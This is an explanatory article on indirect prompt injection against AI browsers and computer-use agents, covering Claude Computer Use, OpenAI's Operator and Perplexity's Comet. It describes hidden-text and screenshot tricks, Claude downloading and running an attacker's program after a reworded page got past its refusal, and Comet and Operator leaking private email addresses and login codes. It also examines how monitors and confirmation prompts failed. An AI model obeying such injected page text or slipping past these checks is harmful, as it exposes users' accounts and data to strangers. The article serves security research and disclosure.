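# Hidden-text and image-based attacks on commercial AI browsers, 2024 to 2025

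## How AI browsers read web pages and how hidden instructions reach them

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in language-model assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. A computer-use agent is a related kind of model that operates a whole computer from screenshots, using the mouse, keyboard and sometimes a command line. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) dates Anthropic's first computer-use release to October 2024. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October.

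These products are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions sit in content the model reads, such as a web page, and not in the user's request. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which someone emails the user instructions for the agent to forward the user's tax documents, and the user later asks for a summary of unread mail. The payload is the text the attacker wants the model to obey, and the trigger is the user action that makes the assistant read it. The payload's placement (here an inbox) determines how much the attacker must control beforehand. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers publicly demonstrated such attacks on commercial products, often with text that the user could not see.

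### From the click to a browser action

Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a security group's teardown of the browser, traces what happens when a user opens a page and asks the assistant to summarise it. The request goes from a panel on the right of the window to Perplexity's servers, where the model runs. The browser can supply the page to the model in several forms. One command returns a simplified outline, another converts the page's code into lightly formatted text, and the browser can also send screenshots to the server.

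The harness, the ordinary code around the model, then assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the page content and usually a record of earlier steps. The model's reply is also text. If the user asked only for a summary, the browser displays a few paragraphs in the panel and takes no further action.

But the same model can also request an action. In Comet, the panel passes that request to a browser extension, which opens a second connection to Perplexity's servers and carries out the commands it receives, such as opening an address, filling in a field or clicking an element. Zenity Labs found that the model can identify an element by a reference number or by its position on the screen. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the same division across AI browsers, where models give an identifier when working from text or coordinates when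 working from an image, and the harness does the clicking. The model then receives the result as new input and chooses the next step.

An assistant can summarise a page in its first reply, without any of the later steps. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a disclosure from the browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib report that the version of Comet they tested could open the user's email while summarising a Reddit discussion, and they ask why an assistant doing only that should be able to.

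### Two routes from the page to the model

A web page has both code and a display that the browser draws from it. *WIPI* (2024), an early paper on attacks against web agents, based its method on the difference between the two. People look at the display, but the tools that fetched pages for language models at the time mostly read the code, so a page could contain text that a model would read and people would not see.

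The first way to show the model a page is to send it text taken from that code. Most simply, the harness sends the markup itself, but this is bulky. Vardanyan shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes up more than a hundred lines. Many systems therefore use the accessibility tree, a condensed outline of headings, links, buttons and text fields that browsers maintain for screen readers. The same field takes two entries in the tree. A third option is to strip out the markup and keep only the words.

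None of these versions matches the screen exactly. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on telling web agents apart, notes that text representations may include elements below the visible part of the page. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the accessibility tree also omits content that the browser draws but that the page's author has marked as hidden from assistive software.

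The second route is a screenshot. The model receives an image of the page and uses it to read the text and decide where to click. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports that Claude's and Gemini's computer-use agents work this way. Atlas may have done so too. Vardanyan, the founder of a company that builds browser agents, inferred this after watching Atlas struggle with the small squares of a calendar in October 2025, but OpenAI had not published the design. Comet used both routes, so an attacker could reach it through either one.

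### Which kinds of hiding work on which route

Whether an AI browser reads a page's text or a screenshot largely determines what an attacker can hide from the user but still pass to the browser. A program that extracts the page's text can read words under a Reddit spoiler tag, which users put over plot details to cover them until a reader clicks. It can also read text made transparent with zero opacity and white text on a white background. It can't recover any of these words from a screenshot taken before anyone clicks or selects anything.

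Low-contrast text leaves a trace in a screenshot, and software can pick up a colour difference that a person scrolling past will miss. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib attacked Comet's screenshot feature with pale blue text on a yellow background. They suspected that Comet used a separate text-recognition step but could not confirm it because Comet's code is closed.

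| Kind of hiding | Text taken from the page's code | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiler tag, unopened | Usually contains the words | Shows only the cover |
| Zero opacity | Usually contains the words | Shows nothing |
| Text in exactly the background colour | Usually contains the words | Shows nothing |
| Low-contrast page text | Contains the words | Contains faint but recoverable letters |
| Low-contrast letters inside a picture | Normally lacks the words | Contains faint but recoverable letters |

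Two programs can extract different text from the same page. For example, an HTML comment, which is a note in the code that browsers never display, reaches a model that receives the raw markup but not one that receives only the extracted words.

Website owners already use some of these methods. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,400 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70 per cent were in places that browsers do not render, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends before the page. In the rendered part of the page, the most common way of hiding instructions was through colour and contrast, with 2,397 cases, while zero opacity accounted for only 20. The colour and contrast count includes any text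 with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, although most people can easily read text just under that threshold. Many of the instructions told scrapers to go away or to output nonsense. Most were not attempts at theft, and only 13 tried to extract secrets.

The form of the text also affects how a model responds to it. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise such pages, the models followed the embedded instruction in 3.9 per cent of runs on plain text stripped of markup and 1.1 per cent of runs on full markup. They attribute the difference to clues in the markup that a passage is hidden, which are lost when the markup is stripped. That is plausible, but full markup also exceeded some models' input limits, and the resulting failed runs may have lowered the 1.1 per cent figure.

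### Why the model cannot simply ignore the page's instructions

Programmers protect databases from malicious input by passing commands and values through separate channels. The harness cannot mark a web page as data in the same way, because a language model has only one input channel. The model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The user's "summarise this page" and a sentence from a stranger's comment are both part of that sequence.

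Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions, which made the problem worse than it had to be. Their first recommendation was to separate the two. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a commentary on Brave's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) answered, "If only it were that easy!" A developer can put markers around the page text and instruct the model to treat everything between them as untrusted, but the markers and the warning are more tokens in the same stream. They may influence the model's output, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the page.

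Willison disagrees with Chaikin and Sahib less than it seems. They also said that once a model has received untrusted text, the browser should treat its output as potentially unsafe, and they wanted an independent check of each proposed action against the user's request. Separation therefore remains reasonable as a precaution, though Willison's objection counts against treating it as a cure. His assessment has held up reasonably well. Writing in October 2026, Iqbal still describes defences inside the model as reducing prompt injection without eliminating it, and argues for limits enforced in code that page content cannot override.

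### The same-origin policy and the logged-in session

Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading data that belongs to a different origin. An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port in a page's address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that the rule is meant to let people visit a site they do not trust without endangering their session on a site they do. If a script on a recipe site asks for the contents of the user's webmail, the browser compares the two origins and refuses the request.

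The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can copy a line from an email and paste it into a recipe site's comment box. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent is automated like a script but moves between sites like a person. It reads the webmail page, then goes to another page and types. Because no script from one origin requests another origin's data, the browser has no request to block.

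W3C also notes that the policy mainly blocks sites from receiving information from one another. They may broadly send it, since otherwise they couldn't link to each other. The hard part for an attacker was always reading the user's private data, which a hijacked agent does for them. The agent can then exfiltrate the data, or send it somewhere the attacker can read, through an action as ordinary as posting a comment.

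Hidden instructions are useful to an attacker because the agent works in the user's logged-in session, where sites already accept the browser as the user and the agent can act without a password. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, write that the agent is "effectively treated as you". Websites have little chance of noticing the agent, since Comet's clicks and keystrokes look the same as human input, according to Zenity Labs. Comet blocked its agent from opening browser settings, local files and any site on a blocklist, but the agent could still open a webmail account unless the site was on that list.

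The attacker may not need the agent to open a second site. Wang and colleagues had users (with invented personal data) complete a task on one page and then move to a page containing a payload. Both Comet and Atlas repeatedly wrote details from the first page into the second, because those details were still in the agent's history. The researchers also found a leak that involved no attacker. When one page embedded another site's page in a frame and the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of everything into a text box, the summary included the embedded site's data every time. They saw no such leaks without a frame or a payload.

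Two other protections weaken along with the same-origin policy. Websites strip executable code from comments before publishing them, but a payload in plain English gets through because it contains no code. Browsers also allow some sensitive steps only right after a click, which Iqbal observes assumes that a person is there. He uses "confused deputy", an old computer security term, for a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

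Vendors can restore part of the barrier. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode for Atlas, in which the agent works without the user's logged-in sessions. It also has the agent show a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve steps such as buying something or sending an email before the agent takes them. The prompt lets the user stop a harmful action, provided that it appears and the user reads it.

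### Reading, steering and harm

A payload that reaches the model may or may not change the model's behavior, and a change in behavior may or may not harm the user. Published demonstrations stop at different stages of this process, and it is rarely clear from the headlines which stage an attack reached.

If hidden text tells the assistant to answer in German, and the assistant instead writes its summary in English and warns of a suspicious passage, the model has only read the payload. A German summary would show that the attacker had steered it. Khodayari and colleagues measured this kind of steering and state that their results do not amount to the compromise of a working agent. They also found six runs in which a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in the panel does not prove that the attack failed.

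To cause harm, hidden instructions need an agent with a tool that can do damage and usually a logged-in session. The agent must also complete several steps without losing track of the task or running into a confirmation prompt. In Brave's Reddit demonstration, Comet completed every step and posted an email address and a one-time login code where the attacker could read them. The written report on Comet's screenshot flaw describes injected commands directing the browser's tools but does not identify any data that left the browser. OpenAI wrote that most earlier automated attack tools had found simple failures, such as a particular output string or a single unintended action, while its own could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

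### Coordinated disclosure

Most of what outsiders know about these flaws comes from coordinated disclosure. Researchers report a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the researchers repeat the attack against the fixed version before anyone publishes. Waiting avoids giving attackers a working method, while eventual publication informs users and pressures the vendor to fix the flaw promptly.

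Brave reported its Opera Neon finding on 14 October 2025, and Opera closed the report three days later as not applicable. Opera then said it had dismissed the report by accident and asked Brave to hold off publishing while it investigated. Opera had deployed a fix by 21 October, and Chaikin and Sahib recount that Brave published only after a retest.

The retest is the least reliable step in these reports. Fixing a conventional bug often permanently corrects one piece of faulty code, whereas a fix for prompt injection may block the reported wording but not similar wordings. Brave retested Comet a day after Perplexity's first fix and found the fix incomplete. After a later test suggested that the flaw was gone, Brave published its findings, but further testing showed that the same kind of attack still worked. In these reports, "patched" means that the researchers' own attacks no longer worked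 on the day they tested them.

Brave was developing its own browsing agent, Leo, while it reported flaws in competitors' products. This is a reason to read its broader claims about the market with some caution, but not to doubt its demonstrations, which led the vendors to ship fixes in the cases of Comet and Opera. Brave's timelines are also uneven. Chaikin and Sahib's timeline for Fellou lists a report on 20 August 2025 and publication on 21 October, with no reply, fix or retest in between.

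## Early previews: Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Operator

Before Comet and Atlas existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger hijacked two earlier agents with visible text on web pages. In October 2024 he got Anthropic's Claude Computer Use to install a program that gave him remote control of its machine. In February 2025 he showed OpenAI's Operator leaking a private email address. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both products.

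### One sentence on the attacker's own page

Anthropic (2024) added computer use to its developer API on 22 October 2024, alongside an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Developers could give the model three tools: one to take screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, one to edit text files, and one to run Linux commands in bash.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that the agent scored 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7 per cent, and people generally score 70 to 75 per cent. Anthropic described its agent as slow and often error-prone, but said it would correct itself and try again when it met an obstacle.

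Rehberger wanted to know whether a web page could make Claude Computer Use install malware. In *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes first setting up a command-and-control server, which intruders use to direct infected computers. He then made a small program that would connect a computer to it, put the program on a web server, and wrote a page that linked to the program. He controlled this page completely, and the attack was triggered by a request that Claude visit it. Claude opened Firefox and entered the address.

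Rehberger used the page to get Claude to run a bash command on his first try. Getting the program onto the machine was harder. In his first versions of the page, he instructed Claude to download it from the command line, but Claude refused, saying that the address was untrusted and the commands were potentially dangerous. Rehberger then cut the page down to one visible sentence asking the reader to download and start the program. Claude clicked the link, and Firefox saved the file.

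The sentence did not include instructions for the next steps. Claude could not find the file in the downloads folder, so it searched from the command line and located it. Linux won't normally run a downloaded program until someone marks the file as executable, so Claude did that and then launched the program. The machine connected to Rehberger's server, and from there he opened a command line on the machine and found his program in the downloads folder.

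Rehberger had written none of these repair steps. Anthropic had presented Claude's ability to work around obstacles as a strength at launch, but it helped the attacker as much as it would have helped the user. It also meant that an agent's low benchmark score was weak evidence that it was safe. Claude failed most of the tasks in OSWorld, but installing one program is a short task, and Claude could recover from the one problem that arose.

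The early refusals show that Claude had some protection against running a stranger's software, but it blocked only one form of the request, and another form with the same result got through. Rehberger does not say how many attempts he made, so his post shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Martin (2024) also found the weakness, reporting in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* on 24 October that injected text could lead the same preview to delete a machine's system files.

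### What Anthropic had told developers

Anthropic had warned in *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for the preview, that Claude would sometimes "follow commands found in content" against the user's wishes, such as those in web pages or images. Willison noticed on launch day that the warning appeared in a big red caution box, both in the documentation and in the notes that came with the demonstration software. Three days after the launch, he linked to Rehberger's attack. Willison (2024) wrote in *ZombAIs* that the attack should surprise nobody who had been paying attention, but he still found it jarring to see how easily it worked.

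The documentation also recommended precautions, and most of them would have made a difference here:

- An allowlist, which restricts the agent to named sites, would have kept Claude off Rehberger's page.
- A virtual machine or container (a sealed-off environment inside a larger computer) with few privileges would not have stopped the program from running, but it would have limited what the program could reach.
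- Withholding account logins and other sensitive data would have left an intruder with less to steal.
- Human approval of consequential steps could have stopped the launch, since the developer's program carried out every command and could have paused before any of them.

These precautions make an agent less useful. An agent on a short allowlist cannot do open-ended research on the web, and an agent that waits for approval at each step saves its user less time. Anthropic left developers to implement the precautions themselves. The sample software ran in a container, so developers who used it unchanged had one of the four precautions in place.

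Anthropic justified releasing the feature by arguing that computer use made existing skills easier to apply without adding dangerous new ones, and that it was better to face the safety problems early than to introduce the feature later with a much more capable model. By that reasoning, a public attack in the first week was a risk Anthropic had more or less accepted. The argument is reasonable for a beta that developers run in isolation, but it gets weaker as people connect the same kind of agent to their real accounts.

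Rehberger's post mentions neither a private report to Anthropic nor a fix. He called the weakness a fundamental design problem in current agents and credited Anthropic with being open about it.

### The safeguards in Operator

OpenAI took on more of the protection itself. It released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and Rehberger paid $200 for a month's access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent used its own remote browser, which it viewed through screenshots and controlled by clicking, scrolling and typing. When a site asked for a password, Operator was supposed to hand control of the browser to the user, who would log in and hand it back.

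Operator's remote browser protected the user's computer, since a hijacked agent had no direct way to run a program there, but the user's accounts were still exposed. Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, so the agent could still be logged in to a site the user had signed in to for an earlier task. On launch day, Willison therefore advised people to start a fresh session for each task.

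In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger describes three safeguards he encountered while testing. One was a notice, shown on some pages, telling the user to monitor what Operator typed and clicked. OpenAI called this watch mode and applied it to sensitive sites such as email, where the agent paused if the user became inactive or moved to another page. Rehberger saw the notice on GitHub and Outlook. He couldn't tell which pages triggered it, but guessed that OpenAI was detecting personal information on the screen.

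Operator could also ask for confirmation in the chat. In one of Rehberger's tests, injected text led the agent to a page for setting an account's status. The agent typed the attacker's words into the box, then stopped and asked Rehberger whether to go ahead.

The most intrusive safeguard was a separate confirmation dialogue, which usually appeared when Operator moved between websites during a complex request. The user could then pause or resume the task. The dialogue appeared after a noticeable delay, sometimes of 20 seconds or more, which suggested to Rehberger that another system was checking the agent's work in the background. This fits OpenAI's description of a monitor, a second model that examined the screen for suspected injections and could pause the agent.

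At its best, the dialogue showed Rehberger exactly what was about to happen and why he was seeing the message. Usually it showed only a warning that the websites might contain instructions that conflicted with his own, without identifying the site or the passage. That warning gives a user little information for judging whether something is wrong, and the easiest course is to press resume.

### A GitHub issue and a private email address

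On most GitHub projects, a stranger can open an issue, which is a public post that reports a bug or proposes a change. Rehberger put his payload in an issue, then posed as a developer who wanted help with it. He either pasted the issue's address into Operator or asked Operator to investigate the issue.

Operator read the issue and followed its instructions. It went to Hacker News, a discussion site where it was logged in to Rehberger's test account, and opened the account's settings. It copied the email address, which other users cannot see, and took it to an outside page that Rehberger had built. The address reached his server without any confirmation from the user.

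Rehberger got the same result with other sites, including The Guardian and Booking.com, where the agent leaked a home address and a phone number. He notes that the sites themselves had no flaw, but asks whether websites should be able to keep AI agents away from sensitive pages, perhaps by having the agents identify themselves.

Other attempts mostly failed. When Rehberger tried to make Operator change account information, it generally stopped and asked for confirmation in the chat. Early in his research, Operator once set his GitHub status without asking, but he could not reproduce this.

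The attack's success also depended on how the user phrased the request, though several wordings worked. Rehberger stresses that both the attack and the defences were probabilistic, so the same page could hijack the agent in one run and set off a warning in another. A single demonstration therefore can't establish how likely an attack is to succeed or, if it fails, that the product is safe.

Rehberger gave OpenAI the details, with videos, about three weeks before he published. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, linked to the published post on 17 February, so OpenAI had the report within days of the product's launch. The demonstrations kept working quite reliably for roughly two weeks after the report, then appeared to stop. Rehberger did not know what OpenAI had changed, and he thought it very likely that other routes of attack remained open.

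Two weeks is quick for a software fix but slower than OpenAI had led people to expect. At launch, the company said it could add suspicious patterns to the monitor within hours. Rehberger's tests had triggered the monitor, so he waited a few days and tried again to see whether it had improved as a result. His retries often worked at first, but he had refined his text in the meantime, so they don't clearly show whether the monitor could now recognise the original.

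He also observed that the safeguards tended to trigger just before a dangerous action, by which time the agent was already under the attacker's control. He compared such agents to potentially malicious insiders, whom a company has to monitor because it can't be sure of their loyalty. Monitoring works only if the safeguards recognise which actions are dangerous, and in the email demonstration Operator's safeguards missed one.

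### What OpenAI had measured before launch

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, gives separate figures for several of these defences. OpenAI had hired testers in twenty countries to attack the agent, and it based part of its evaluation on what they found.

| What OpenAI tested | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model follows injected instructions | 31 scenarios | 62% with no mitigations, 47% with prompting alone, 23% in the final model |
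| Whether the monitor catches injections | 77 attempts from testing sessions | 99% recall, 90% precision |
| Whether the monitor raises false alarms | 13,704 ordinary screens | 46 flagged |
| Whether the agent asks for confirmation when it should | 607 tasks in 20 categories | 92% on average |

The first row is the closest to an attack success rate. OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which an older version of the model had followed injected text, and checked automatically whether the new model did the same. Prompting alone (warning the model in its standing instructions) reduced susceptibility from 62 to 47 per cent. The final model was at 23 per cent, or about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the results by hand and judged that only one of the remaining cases was truly concerning, and the monitor had caught it.

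These percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use. The scenarios were old failures, so they showed only whether OpenAI had fixed problems it already knew about. None was written by someone who could try an attack on the finished product, watch its response and try again, as Rehberger did a few days later.

The monitor's figures look much stronger. It missed one attempt out of 77, a borderline case that did not fool Operator anyway. OpenAI also reported that after one testing session it raised the monitor's recall, the share of real attacks it flagged, from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. The quick repair is impressive, but it makes the 99 per cent less useful for predicting how the monitor will handle new attacks. Before the update, the monitor missed about a fifth of the attacks in the set, and nothing in the card suggests that it would do better against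 the next unfamiliar batch.

False alarms were rare, at about one in every 300 screens, but an agent takes many screenshots during a task. A 30-screen task would have produced a false alarm up to one time in ten. If the monitor interrupted much more often than this, people would learn to dismiss its warnings, so OpenAI could not simply make it stricter.

The 92 per cent confirmation figure comes from a different kind of test, and is the share of cases in which the agent asked for confirmation when OpenAI's list of risky actions required it. It does not measure how often the agent asks when an attacker is trying to prevent it from asking. OpenAI had designed confirmations mainly to catch the agent's own mistakes. When it ran 100 typical requests without safeguards, it found 13 errors, five of which were serious or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person.

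In one of OpenAI's own examples, Operator checks an inbox and finds a planted message. It tells the user that they sent it an email asking it to complete a survey, and asks whether to proceed. OpenAI presents this as a successful mitigation, and it is, because the agent stopped. But Operator had misidentified the sender, and the confirmation left it to the user to notice.

The card gives no success rate for attacks against all the layers together. Readers can't calculate one by multiplying the rates for the model and the monitor, because OpenAI tested them on different sets of attacks, and an injection that fools one may well be more likely to fool the other. OpenAI wrote that many of its safeguards relied on machine learning, that making such systems robust against adversaries was still an open research problem, and that it expected people to invent new injections. Rehberger objected mostly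 to OpenAI's wording. OpenAI had described a hostile website as "misaligned", which he thought made an attack sound less serious than it was.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator from its GPT-4o model to the newer o3. OpenAI (2025) reran the test of 31 scenarios and reported 20 per cent, down from 23 per cent, a difference of about one scenario. The company left the monitor unchanged and described it as the primary layer of defence. It also wrote that confirmations dealt with most of the risk of the agent leaking private data, but it was discussing accidental leaks. Three months earlier, Rehberger had shown that a deliberate leak could happen without any confirmation.

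### How the two attacks differ

The Claude attack required the agent to visit a page that belonged to the attacker. Rehberger sent it there himself in the demonstration, but a real attacker would have to get the page into search results, or persuade the user or the agent to follow a link. The Operator attack started on GitHub, which developers visit every day and have good reason to trust. Posting there is free, and an attacker can choose a project whose maintainers are likely to use an agent to work through their issues. Rehberger still needed a page of his own, but only to receive the stolen data, and the user didn't need to know about it.

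The possible damage also differed. Claude had a command line and could run any program on its machine, so an attacker who got in would keep control after the agent had finished its task, without needing any logged-in account. Operator had only a browser on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker was limited to what the agent could do with the accounts it was logged in to. That limit gives most people little protection, because a disposable container may hold nothing of value, but a browser with an open email account can lead to almost everything else they use.

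Neither attack needed to hide its text. Both agents worked from screenshots, where most hidden text would have been invisible to them too, so visible text was the most reliable choice. An attacker who uses visible text relies on the user not reading the page before the agent acts on it. This was fairly likely with these products, since people used them to avoid browsing themselves. OpenAI introduced watch mode to address this, but it could only check that the user was present and active, not whether they were reading.

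### What replaced the two previews

Nobody can repeat the first demonstration against the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic has retired it. Anthropic gave notice in August 2025 that it would retire the model that October (*Model deprecations*), and Releasebot's copy of the company's announcements, *Anthropic API Release Notes*, lists the retirement under 28 October.

Anthropic still offers computer use, although it has retired the earlier model. It announced in *Build production agents with computer use* that the feature was out of beta, and the version in its current documentation dates from August 2026. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* repeats the 2024 warning almost word for word. Since that warning, the company has trained the model to resist injections and added classifiers (small models that sort content into categories) that scan screenshots and other tool results.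 When a classifier flags something, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off.

The newer version also lets Claude request several actions in one turn, so the agent could complete a whole sequence before anyone saw it. Anthropic advises developers who use human approval to ask for it before each action. For tasks that stay within web pages, the company now recommends a separate browser tool. It has also sold browsing directly to consumers since August 2025, when its *Claude in Chrome release notes* (2025) announced a browser extension for an initial 1,000 subscribers.

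Operator lasted about six months as a separate product. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI built Operator's main functions into ChatGPT agent, and it announced on its help page *ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the standalone site would close within weeks. The new product kept the confirmations, the monitor and watch mode, but OpenAI warned on the same page that these measures did not remove all risk. In its example, which is Rehberger's Operator attack with a more valuable target, a malicious comment sends the agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and pass it to a hostile website.

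OpenAI has also discontinued ChatGPT agent and now directs its users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud-based browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that the company would shut Atlas on 9 August and move its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app. The weakness has carried over from one product to the next. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), injections that arrived directly in the chat rarely succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but those that came through tools and outside content, the route Rehberger had used, succeeded more often.

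## Perplexity Comet: instructions behind a Reddit spoiler tag

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers of its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Comet's agent worked in users' everyday browser, so it could act in any account they were logged in to. OpenAI's Operator had used a remote browser, where users had to log in to each account separately. On 25 July, Brave told Perplexity that a stranger's comment on Reddit could make Comet publish a login code from the user's email.

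Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, did the research. He and Sahib found the flaw while comparing Comet and other existing products with Leo, the competing agent Brave was building.

### From the comment to the login code

The attack started with a Reddit comment that contained instructions behind a spoiler tag. The instructions were in plain English, so Reddit did not disable them as it would have disabled a script. The tag hid them from people reading the thread but not from Comet. In a long thread, an attacker might hardly need the tag, since someone who asks for a summary has probably not read every comment. The tag would still make other readers less likely to notice the instructions and report them.

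The user then clicked Comet's button for summarising the current page. The button belongs to the browser, so a script on a web page can't press it, but that didn't protect the user, who clicked it willingly. Comet did everything after that without further input.

Comet opened the user's account page at Perplexity and extracted the email address. A script on Reddit could have requested the same page, but the same-origin policy would have prevented it from reading the response. A site can use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) to let specific other origins read its data, but sites don't normally do this for private account pages. Comet didn't need that permission because it visited the page directly and read it.

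The next step was to obtain a one-time code, which Perplexity emails to people logging in. The payload sent Comet to a login page where the user's existing session did not apply, and Comet entered the email address and requested the code. Websites usually protect their forms against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page triggers a background request that reuses the user's session. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes such an attack on ChatGPT's memory. A common defence is to put a secret value in each form and reject any submission without it. A script on another site can't read the secret, but Comet loaded the real form and submitted it normally.

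That defence matters less for a login form, since anyone who knows an email address can usually request a code for it. The account is normally safe because the code goes to an inbox that only its owner can open. Comet could open the inbox too, because the user was already logged in to Gmail, and it read the code there. The same-origin policy would again have stopped a script from doing this, but Gmail accepted Comet's requests because they came from the owner's own session.

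Finally, Comet replied to the original comment with the email address and the code, which the attacker could then read and use to take over the Perplexity account. A script on another site would again have lacked the secret value needed to submit Reddit's form. Sites can also use a content security policy, which limits where scripts on a page may send data. Neither measure applied here, because Comet posted the reply as the logged-in user through Reddit's own form.

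### What had to be true

The attack depended on several conditions, some of them easier to meet than others:

- The user opened the thread in Comet and asked for a summary.
- The comment was in the part of the page that Comet passed to its model.
- The user was logged in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit.
- The open Gmail account received mail for the address on the Perplexity account.
- Comet completed every step without stopping to ask for approval.
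- The attacker saw the reply before the code expired or somebody used it.

Comet's early users were very likely logged in to Perplexity, since most of them were paying for it. Many probably also had Gmail open. They were less likely to be logged in to Reddit, because people can read most threads without an account. If a user wasn't logged in to Reddit, Comet could still have collected the address and the code, but it could not have posted them as a reply.

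The attacker could not easily choose a victim, but could leave the comment in a busy thread and wait. In August 2025 the attack would have reached few people, because Perplexity was still restricting access to Comet. Perplexity made the browser free for everyone on 2 October, and PPC Land reports that millions had joined the waiting list by then. Chaikin and Sahib do not give a success rate.

### Reddit as the return channel

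The attack on Comet used Reddit both to deliver the payload and to return the stolen data to the attacker. Rehberger also delivered his payload to Operator through a public site, but he had to build his own page to receive the email address. The Comet attacker needed only a free Reddit account, not a domain or server, and could collect the data by opening the thread.

This also made the theft harder to spot. A security filter can block traffic to an unfamiliar address, but here the browser sent the data to Reddit, which the user was already visiting. Blocking Reddit would have stopped this attack, but the same method could work on any site where the agent can read a stranger's post and reply to it.

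The public reply had drawbacks for the attacker. Anyone else in the thread could have used the code first, the victim might have noticed a strange comment under their name, and Reddit could have deleted both comments. An attacker watching the thread might not have cared, because login codes are useful for only a short time. For the victim, a public reply was worse than a private leak because anyone could connect their Reddit username to their email address.

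### The fix and the retests

Brave published its findings 26 days after reporting them. Its timeline records one failed fix before publication and another afterwards.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and introduced a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave found the fix incomplete and sent more details |
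| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw |
| 20 August | Brave published its findings |
| By 25 August | Brave added that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and said it had reported the problem again |

The last date comes from Willison, who mentioned Brave's update in his commentary of 25 August. Some news coverage misdates the first report. PPC Land puts it on 20 August, the day of publication, and SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* puts it on 11 August, the day of the notice. Both leave out the weeks when Perplexity was already working on the problem.

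Perplexity produced its first fix within two days, but neither it nor Brave explained what the fixes changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Perplexity restricted what the agent could do or only made the model better at recognising the payload. Brave's later results fit the second possibility better. In October, Brave reported that Comet's screenshot feature was also vulnerable.

### How Perplexity described the flaw

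Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, said, "This vulnerability is fixed." He said the company had a robust bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws, and had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair this one. According to SQ Magazine, Perplexity confirmed the patch to the news site CNET after Brave published.

Dwyer's statement seems to contradict Brave's update, but both could be accurate because the two companies may have been describing different things. By "this vulnerability", Dwyer could have meant the specific attack that Brave reported in July. Brave's update concerned that kind of attack in general, including versions that Perplexity had not yet seen. Brave's update is more useful to someone deciding whether to use Comet, because an attacker can change the wording of an attack.

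Dwyer's statement did not rate the flaw's severity or dispute Brave's rating. Chaikin and Sahib considered the flaw very serious. They wrote that the same-origin policy and CORS were "all effectively useless" against such an attack, and that it could give access to bank accounts, company systems, private email and cloud storage. Their demonstration supports the claim about email, since Comet read a message in Gmail. They did not show Comet taking money from a bank or extracting saved passwords, although SQ Magazine's summary lists passwords and banking data among what attackers could steal. A bank may ask for further proof of identity before a payment, so an open session would not always be enough to take money. But email access is serious by itself, because many services send login codes and password resets by email.

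Perplexity had advertised Comet to businesses as having security and privacy "already built into the core", according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. It also knew about the general danger. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit Perplexity commissioned in April 2025, before the launch, which showed that a page could steal Gmail messages when a user asked for a summary. By 22 October, Perplexity's security team was calling malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

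### Brave's four proposals

Chaikin and Sahib suggested four changes that they said could have prevented attacks of this kind. The first was for the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's contents and always treat the contents as untrusted. Willison objected that a model receives both as one stream of tokens. He wrote that people had been discussing the problem for nearly three years and that, despite many attempts, nobody had demonstrated a convincing way for a model to tell the two apart.

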